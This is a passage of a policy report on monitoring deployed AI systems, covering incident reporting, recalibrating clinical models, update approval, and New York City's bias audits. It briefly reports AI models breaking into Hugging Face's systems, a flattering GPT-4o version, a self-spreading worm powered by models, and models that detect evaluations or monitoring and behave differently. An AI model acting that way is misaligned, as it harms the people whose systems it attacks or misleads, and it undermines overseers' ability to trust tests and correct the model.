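AI policy experts disagree about which near misses companies should have to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes making near-miss reports compulsory. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators. California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell below the state's reporting threshold.

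The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary reporting of near misses. It argues that broad reporting requirements would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in opposing such requirements, but the risk of overload is real. A reasonable compromise would be to make reports compulsory for a short list of grave near misses, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, and leave the rest to a confidential voluntary scheme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours combining compulsory and voluntary reporting, with a third channel for reports from the public.

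Aviation's reporting scheme would be hard to copy for AI. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears a fine or the loss of a licence, and the regulator can promise not to impose either. An AI company also fears lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator cannot prevent. Removing names protects pilots well because any of many thousands could have sent a report, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a technical description may be enough to identify the sender.

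Pilots also usually notice when two aircraft come too close, but people seldom notice a missing sepsis alert or a biased shortlist. Even a perfect confidential scheme would therefore receive few reports of such faults.

One planned AI exchange so far lacks the features that encourage people to report to aviation's scheme. In August 2026, an industry group associated with the chip company NVIDIA announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). According to TinyFish, reports would go to the group instead of an independent body. The group intends to remove identifying details but has not yet built a way to do so. Companies that disclose a problem would get no formal protection.

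### Why companies hold back

A company that reports a dangerous answer creates evidence that an injured person's lawyer could use. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends piloting such rules. The protection should cover only the report, so that the overdosed child's parents could still sue using the app's own records. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for any injury by reporting it first. IAPS also proposes punishing deliberate or negligent misreporting, which would make it riskier to leave the worst facts out of a report.

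The United States already has legal protection of this kind for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of an attack with each other or with the government. When the law lapsed temporarily in September 2025, some companies said they would continue to share, while others would not commit to doing so, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. By mid-November 2026, the law was again close to expiry, while a federal AI task force was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)). Companies are unlikely to set up routine reporting if the law that protects them may lapse within months.

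Commercial secrecy is a second obstacle. If a company reveals which industries use its model, rivals could learn where to look for customers. Governments could collect these figures in confidence and publish only totals. But Stein and colleagues warn that when governments promise full confidentiality, commercial interests can conflict with public safety. In the overdose example, secrecy about the host's customers should not stop the government from warning the developers of the other five apps.

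Publishing the number of faults each company reports can also make the most careful company look worse than its rivals. Suppose one company finds 18 of the 20 faults in its product, while a rival finds 10 of 50. If both report everything they find, the first reports almost twice as many faults, although its product has fewer than half as many. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing how much each company monitors alongside its fault count.

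Antitrust law makes companies cautious about talking to competitors, because shared information can help them fix prices or divide up a market. The Frontier Model Forum therefore limits what its members share and lets them use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. It also warns that companies will share less if telling the forum about a problem could oblige them to tell a regulator. Keeping this sharing separate from reporting to regulators makes sense, provided that telling competitors never excuses a company from a compulsory report on the same event.

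Privacy law restricts the sharing of conversations, especially those about health, but organisations often don't need to share them. The six app developers could find the fault in version 8 by sharing the number of dosing questions and known overdoses for each model version. Investigators would need full conversations only later, to work out why the model gave the wrong dose, and could ask the few users involved for consent.

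Publishing exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards can teach others to do it too, so it makes sense to send the method to developers first and give the public only a general description.

### Reports from outside the companies

These remedies apply to companies that have something to report, but the developer of an open model often has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models to power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The models adapted the worm's strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, the first reports would probably come from its victims.

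Employees can also report problems that their company will not. In the Paris Call, governments promise secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. These channels would help an engineer who knows that a company is hiding a dangerous test result, but might not be open to one who finds a bias in a single product.

Members of the public rarely know which model they used, let alone which version. An app could solve this by attaching a reference number to each answer and storing the model version under that number. The parent in the overdose example could then give the number to the hospital, and an investigator could trace the answer to version 8 without reading anyone else's conversations.

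## What happens after an alarm?

Once the apps' wrong doses have been traced to version 8, somebody still has to decide whether to leave that version running, repair it or go back to version 7. A sensible order is to confirm that the signal is real, grade its severity, save the records, find the cause, choose a response, test it, tell the people affected and return to normal use. If people are in immediate danger, the system has to be stopped first.

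### From the alarm to the cause

Suppose the hospital's sepsis alert deteriorates about once in ten years. If its chart gives a false alarm every 2.7 years, nearly four alarms in five will be false. With the stricter chart, which gives a false alarm every 33 years, about one in four will be. Before suspecting the model, staff can rule out simpler explanations, such as a laboratory that changed its units or a new way of recording sepsis. They should also check whether the alert has prevented some of the cases it predicted.

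Sidhu and colleagues describe triage as separating false alarms from genuine incidents and giving each incident a severity level, which determines who responds. They found no standard classification for AI incidents, so one hospital's "moderate" may be another's "severe". A fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, which means five more missed patients a month, is urgent but leaves a little time to investigate, whereas an app that recommends ten times the right dose has to be dealt with immediately.

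A hasty repair can destroy the evidence, so staff should first save the faulty version and the cases it handled. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep organisational records, such as who approved changes after release and which safeguards were supposed to be in place, because the cause may be a management decision.

To find the cause, staff can run the same stored cases through the current version and the previous one. If the previous version catches cases that the current one misses, the update is probably the cause. If both versions miss the same cases, the cause may be a change in the patients, the equipment or the way staff record data.

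### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the decision threshold | The scores still rank people well, but there are too many missed cases or false alarms | Reducing one kind of error increases the other |
| Recalibrate | The ranking is sound, but the probabilities are too high or too low | The ranking stays the same |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | It takes many recent cases with known outcomes, and a new round of tests |
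| Go back to an earlier version | An update caused the fault | Users lose whatever the update improved |
| Suspend | Harm could continue during the investigation, and staff can work without the system | Users lose the system's benefits in the meantime |
| Withdraw | The system has the wrong goal, or no repair passes its tests | Staff need a permanent replacement |

Returning to an earlier version is quick because nobody has to understand the fault first. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. It doesn't help if the world has changed, since the older version will usually be even more out of date. For models whose performance declines gradually, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026) recommends starting with simple recalibration, then partial or full retraining if necessary.

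### Recalibration

*Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) points out that a model can still rank patients well when its probabilities have become wrong. For example, if sepsis has become less common, a model's scores may now be too high.

| Patients | Original score | Cases predicted | Cases that occurred | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 60 | 32 | 5% |
| 300 | 20% | 60 | 33 | 11% |
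| 100 | 40% | 40 | 25 | 25% |

The model predicted 160 cases, but only 90 occurred. Halving every patient's odds corrects the scores. The odds are the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis, so a score of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Half of that is 0.125, which is a probability of 0.125/1.125 = 11%. The general formula is

ln(new odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(old odds)

Here the intercept *a* is ln(0.5) = −0.69 and the slope *b* is 1. Analysts estimate both from recent patients. As long as *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

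The hospital must also reconsider its threshold. With an alert threshold of 20%, the hospital would flag 400 patients using the original scores, including 58 of the 90 cases. Using the recalibrated scores, it would flag only 100 patients, including 25 cases. To keep flagging the same 400 patients, it would have to lower the threshold to 11%.

Recalibration can't repair a model that predicts the wrong thing. The health-risk score that predicted cost ranked some sicker patients below healthier ones. Recalibrating it would have left patients in the same order, so the repair required a new prediction target.

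### Updating on too little data

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested five strategies for updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model from the records of 2,853 US patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. They then applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, when the death rate was 13.2%. Each quarter, they updated the model using that quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. A quarter had on average 456 patients and 60 deaths.

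The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better.

| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated at each update | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 |
| Recalibrate the intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 |
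| Let statistical tests choose the update | 7 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 |

The AUC changed slightly even with recalibration because each quarter had its own correction. Refitting the whole model every quarter was no better than leaving it unchanged, probably because 60 deaths are too few to estimate 15 numbers reliably. Refitting it each quarter on the latest two years of patients instead improved the Brier score to 0.113, as good as recalibration.

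According to the paper's abstract, every strategy did better with more frequent updating, but in the detailed results refitting did better at longer intervals, because each update then used more data. The differences are also small, and even the best strategies scored only slightly better than the 0.115 that would come from giving every patient the average risk of 13.2%. No transplant programme could have updated its model as promptly as the study did, because doctors must wait a year to learn which patients survived that long. The study is therefore better evidence against refitting on few cases than for any particular updating schedule.

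### How an update can do harm

An updated system learns from data that the old system helped to shape. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (2021) describes this problem for T-MACS, an algorithm that helps emergency doctors with early diagnosis.

Suppose 100 patients have symptoms that, without early treatment, would lead to sepsis in 40 of them. The hospital's model gives them a risk of 40%, staff treat them early, and 20 develop sepsis. A model retrained on these records will give the next such patients a risk of 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, staff will get no warning about them, and the sepsis rate may rise back to 40%. To avoid this, the hospital has to account for treatment when it retrains the model, as it does when it monitors accuracy.

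An update can also help most people while harming a smaller group. Suppose a model gives each of 900 men and 100 women a risk of 20%, but the true risk is 10% for the men and 20% for the women. The average risk is 11%, so recalibrating on everyone together lowers all the scores to 11%. The men's scores are now nearly right, but the women's, which were correct before, are far too low.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how updating models affects different groups of patients, using 1.7 million operations on US veterans, 91% of them men. They trained three models on operations performed in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Over the next ten years, they recalibrated each model when its overall calibration worsened. Without updates, the gap in accuracy between men and women grew in all three models. Updating brought the gap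 almost back to its original size for readmission and reduced its growth for death, but did not change it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

An update can widen the gap between groups without hurting anyone. In later years, the updated pneumonia model had a larger difference in calibration between men and women than the original, because updating had improved predictions more for men. Rejecting the update to keep the gap small would have left the men worse off without helping the women. A clearer drawback was that the updated readmission model caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had in 2013. The study was exploratory and used a single health system, but it shows that someone should check each group's results before and after an update.

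Small losses can also add up. Five updates that each lower accuracy by two points may seem acceptable individually, but together they lower it by ten. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) therefore recommends testing a modified device against both the original version and the most recent one.

### Approving updates in advance

US manufacturers generally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve specified changes when it first authorises the device. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It also names any triggers for retraining, such as drift or a certain amount of new data.

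In one of the FDA's invented examples, a manufacturer plans to retrain a patient monitor so that it gives fewer false alarms, without letting its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) fall by more than a set margin. If the retrained version passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record this and not release the update. If the retrained monitor can also predict a crisis, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan did not cover it.

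The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may break the law. The guidance includes a question about whether the manufacturer has criteria for going back to an earlier version, but doesn't require them. The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three main parts. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%).

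Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans, has already been updated under such a plan. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when these are missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The second version detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of patients without the disease, up from 86.6%.

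These gains could easily be due to chance, but the test only had to show that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse, a margin the plan had set in advance. That margin is generous for a program that originally caught 41% of cases. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The scans were collected between 2005 and 2018, so the results do not show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners.

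The EU AI Act similarly requires no new compliance assessment for a change that the provider already defined in the first. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### The duty to correct

Under the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and tell the authorities. The *Article 20* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these duties the same start dates as the other high-risk duties.

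This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. If the Dublin firm's CV-ranking program no longer met the Act's accuracy requirements, the firm would have to act even if nobody could show that an applicant had missed out on a job. But the Act lets the firm choose the remedy, and the firm has a financial interest in choosing the cheapest.

### Who may switch it off

A nurse who sees a sepsis alert behaving strangely at night may not know whether to ignore it, disable it or call someone. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker wants health systems to decide who has the authority to act before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates the decisions to override the system immediately, suspend it across a unit, and put it back into use. It suggests testing the arrangements with drills.

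Whoever is using the system should make the first decision, because waiting for permission could hurt a patient. Suspending the system across a unit affects many more people, so a named manager should make that decision, with a deputy available at all hours. The person who approves the restart should not be under pressure to meet the unit's targets. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give the people who oversee those systems the necessary authority (Article 26, AI Act Service Desk), but it doesn't assign these decisions to particular roles.

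Stopping a system can also do harm. If the sepsis alert catches 35 of 50 cases a month, and staff would have noticed 30 of those 35 without it, suspending it delays treatment for five patients a month. The hospital can weigh these delays against the false alarms and misplaced trust only if it knows how well staff do without the alert, which is easiest to measure before they start using it. Davis and colleagues mention a hospital sepsis model that staff temporarily disabled early in the pandemic, after its alerts rose by 43%. Such frequent alerts can take staff away from patients who need care.

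Before restarting the alert, the hospital can run the repaired version without showing its scores to staff. This test would need about 165 sepsis cases, more than three months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the alert was still catching 70% of cases. Running the repaired version on stored cases from the period of the fault is much faster. Once the alert is back in use, the hospital should restart its control chart, set a new baseline if the update has changed the alert's performance, and tell staff what has changed.

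### Redress

Repairing a system does not help the people already affected by its errors. In the X-ray example, the hospital could run the corrected program on every image taken since the new scanner arrived, and ask a radiologist to reread those that only the corrected version flags. Some of the missed tumours may still be treatable, so this review should begin as soon as a reliable version is available, even if the investigation is unfinished.

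Article 20 does not require the provider to inform patients or job applicants. The provider often doesn't know who they are, so the deployer is usually in the best position to contact them. The deployer should explain what went wrong and what they can do about it, even if it is still unsure whether a particular person was affected.

The right remedy depends on what can still be undone. A bank can reconsider a loan application without the faulty score, and a benefits office can pay what it wrongly withheld. A hospital can't undo the damage from a late diagnosis, but it can offer care and compensation.

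When a system has treated groups unequally, it may be impossible to tell which individuals lost out. Suppose the CV-ranking program shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. About six in every 100 women missed an interview because of the difference, but nobody can tell from these figures which six. The chain could rerun the applications through a corrected program, though that program will make mistakes too. Having a person review the applications of all 76 rejected women in every 100 would cost more, but it would include all six. Both remedies require the chain to have kept the applications and a way to reach the applicants.

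## Does monitoring work, and what holds it back?

None of these remedies can begin until somebody notices the fault. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 public incidents to find out who noticed them and whether the organisations responsible seemed to be monitoring their systems. The way the study scored incidents produced much of the apparent effect of monitoring, so the results are weaker evidence for monitoring than they look.

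### What 480 public incidents show

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, which then held 1,365 records. Mumtaz and colleagues kept 1,123 that dated from 2020 to 2026 and concerned governance after release. They excluded deliberate misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568, and then removed scams, copyright disputes and other marginal cases in two rounds of manual review. They then used software to search the reports on each incident for words that suggested monitoring, disclosure, repairs or withdrawal.

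Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. In 77.1% of incidents, the software found no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act describes. But organisations often acted once a problem was public, as 57.5% of incidents led to some form of recall, suspension or removal.

The 5% figure does not reliably measure the share of faults that internal monitoring catches, because faults that companies find and quietly repair seldom enter public databases. Suppose companies catch 900 of 1,000 faults themselves and disclose five, while outsiders find the other 100 and report 95. Internal monitoring would then account for 5% of the incidents in the database, although it had caught 90% of the faults. In Microsoft's internal records, which include incidents that never became public, people reported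 only 38% of incidents in generative AI services and monitors reported the rest.

The 77.1% figure needs similar caution and is better understood as the share of incidents in which the public record gave no sign of monitoring. A news story about a wrongful arrest is unlikely to mention whether the software's developer tracks its error rate. Mumtaz and colleagues classed these incidents as non-compliant, although they had a separate category for insufficient evidence. That label is also legally premature, since the Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems do not take effect until December 2027. They used software to classify the incidents and have yet to compare its classifications with experts' judgements.

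The study's main finding comes from comparing incidents that internal monitoring detected with all the others. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages. The second row uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations.

| | Detected internally (24) | Detected by others (456) |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring duty | 21 (87.5%) | 24 (5.3%) |
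| High or moderate alignment with NIST's framework | 23 (95.8%) | 265 (58.1%) |

The gap in the first row is partly a result of how the monitoring duty was scored. The score combined how the incident came to light with words about monitoring in the reports, so an incident caught by a company's own monitoring started with an advantage over one found by a journalist. If the score had used only the method of detection, the gap would have been 100% against 0%, whatever the companies had done.

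The second row is a fairer comparison because most of its criteria concern what the organisation did afterwards, such as repairing the system or disclosing the problem. There the ratio falls from about 17 to 1.65. Some of the remaining difference probably arises because the public often learns of internally detected faults from the company itself, and a company that discloses a fault will usually describe how it responded. Mumtaz and colleagues consider it plausible that monitoring directly improves compliance, but acknowledge that organisations with internal monitoring may simply be better run.

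### Does monitoring reduce harm?

Even a perfect comparison of compliance would not answer the more important question of whether monitoring prevents harm, because an organisation can follow every monitoring rule and still hurt people. Mumtaz and colleagues say that they could not run a controlled experiment.

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of parts of the monitoring process. Davis and colleagues found that recalibrating hospital models when their calibration worsened improved some predictions, though it did not always narrow the gap between men and women. Using paired advertisements, Imana and colleagues showed that Meta's system, which repeatedly measures and adjusts an ad's audience, made that audience more balanced. Neither study measured whether fewer patients died or more families found homes, so they provide little direct evidence that monitoring reduces harm. Individual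 cases add some evidence. For example, OpenAI would hardly have withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o within days without users' complaints and its own checks.

A randomised trial of monitoring would be difficult because serious faults are uncommon. Suppose 40 hospitals use a sepsis alert and 20 of them, chosen at random, monitor it. If each hospital's alert deteriorates about once in ten years, a one-year trial would include about four faults, two in each group, which is far too few to compare. Researchers could instead plant faults in a copy of the system running on stored records and measure how long the hospital's staff take to notice them. This would test detection cheaply, but it wouldn't show whether the hospital would act on a real alarm.

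### New York City's bias audits

New York City offers evidence on whether organisations measure their systems when the law requires it. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor divides each racial and sex group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, but the law sets no minimum for this ratio.

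The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether this is the case, so two companies could use the same software and only the one that admits to relying on it this heavily would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits for 18 of the 391 employers and notices for 13. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that the law does not cover it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

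The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below the four-fifths mark. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fell below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit but did not post it. An employer with poor results has a financial reason not to post them. The city's fines for a single continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a poor published ratio would help the plaintiff.

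*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That need not contradict the earlier result, because a single audit contains many ratios.

Yearly repetition makes these audits a form of monitoring, but it was patchy. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit, so they could not have detected later changes. Employers sometimes posted a new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier figures readers needed for comparison.

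Missing data weakened the results further. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under this kind of worst-case assumption. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%. Some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so their audits could not show how the tool treats applicants.

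In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

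Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also took its 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits, so it would have missed any company that used a tool and posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of the problems matches DLA Piper's.

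The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to study why complaints were so rare. This leaves a serious gap, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone how it scored others.

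Wright and colleagues point out that none of this shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told them it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. That removes any bias the software introduced, but leaves applicants to human reviewers, whose bias no one has to measure.

Enforcement may become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), although it may not give bias audits more attention. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell people about the tools but need not audit them, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when they judge a discrimination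 claim, so testing could help an employer's defence.

### The barriers that NIST recorded

New York at least told auditors which ratio to calculate, but participants in the NIST workshops often had no such guidance. Rao and colleagues record complaints that it is unclear what to monitor, which commercial tools anyone has assessed, and what to do when an anomaly appears. Without agreed methods, staff may measure whatever is easiest to count. People can also learn to improve a number without improving the system. If a shop judges its chatbot by how few customers ask for a human, its staff could improve the score by hiding the button that lets customers ask.

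Cost is another barrier, especially when people have to check the results. If a hospital with 100 AI tools reviewed 200 records a month for each, at five minutes per record, it would need about ten full-time staff. Agents may cost more to monitor because their tasks are long. Some researchers expect developers to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs, a "monitorability tax", to keep agents' behaviour open to inspection.

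Organisations need qualified staff as well as money, but participants found experts hard to hire. One warned that organisations without them could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Internal procedures also cause delays, and it can take months for an organisation to approve a field study or for a new employee to start work.

Competition discourages companies from spending on monitoring. Participants described pressure to move fast even where mistakes are dangerous, and said vendors have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Fear of lawsuits keeps companies from reporting incidents and can also discourage them from looking for faults.

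Poor visibility affects deployers as well as developers. A company may not know what a vendor does with its data. It also may not know which employees use chatbots through personal accounts, which makes that use hard to monitor.

These barriers reinforce one another. If buyers cannot tell good monitoring from bad, they will not pay extra for it, and vendors then have little reason to provide it. Agreed methods would therefore help with these incentives as well as the technical problem. But Local Law 144 prescribed a measure and still produced few published audits, so standards are unlikely to be enough without enforcement. We cannot tell from the workshops which barrier matters most. They may also understate how common indifference is, since people who attend a workshop on monitoring already care about it.

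### Does monitoring excuse weak testing?

A developer that expects to catch faults after release may test less beforehand, which makes its first users the test subjects. There is some reason for this worry, because few medical AI devices have been tested in clinical trials and monitoring takes time to detect faults. In the earlier sepsis example, the faster of the two strict charts took 3.7 months on average to detect the fall in the catch rate, by which time the alert would have missed about 18 more patients. If a fault is present from the start, a test on stored records could reveal it before anyone is hurt.

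Rao and colleagues treat monitoring as a complement to such tests, because no test can include a scanner that the hospital has not yet bought. A newer reason to do both is that some models can detect an evaluation and may behave differently in ordinary use. A model might also behave better when it detects monitoring, so neither check is safe to rely on alone.

The objection is therefore a good argument against accepting a monitoring plan in place of a test the developer could have run, but a weak one against monitoring itself, because monitoring can improve later tests. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its pre-launch checks.

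### Can companies watch themselves?

One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". New York's experience suggests that hiring an outside auditor does not resolve this doubt. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who has much discretion under the city's rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

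Public bodies have the same conflict of interest. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its own agencies to declare which AI tools they use, and that some of its risk assessments are voluntary.

But outsiders cannot take over all the monitoring, because the company has the logs and can stop the system fastest. It would be better to leave daily measurement to the company and give other decisions to someone else, such as a regulator. The regulator could choose the measure and the auditor, charge companies a fee to pay for the audits, and recheck a random sample of the raw records. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive and keep old versions available. An archive would not reveal employers that never commissioned an audit, so the regulator would still need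 the power and staff to find them.

### Does watching the system mean watching its users?

A developer that stores conversations about illnesses, debts and affairs to look for faults also creates a record that others could steal, demand in court or use for another purpose. Removing names may not be enough to protect users' identities. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details in an incident report could help an outsider identify an AI agent's user.

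Much monitoring does not require anyone to read private conversations. A hospital can compare its sepsis alerts with diagnoses already on record, and a developer can send test questions to its chatbot. When its software detects talk of suicide, a therapy app could record only the model version and whether the chatbot gave a crisis number. Staff would ask for the user's consent before reading the full conversation.

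With this design, if the software fails to recognise a suicidal message, the app's record will show nothing wrong, and only someone who reads the conversation could discover the mistake. The developer could ask volunteers to share their conversations, but people in the worst distress may be the least likely to agree. Harms this grave may justify letting a few trained reviewers read a small random sample, provided that users know about it, the company deletes the copies soon afterwards, and the reviewers may use what they read only to protect users and repair the system. It would be much harder to justify reading the same conversations to find out whether people like the chatbot's tone.
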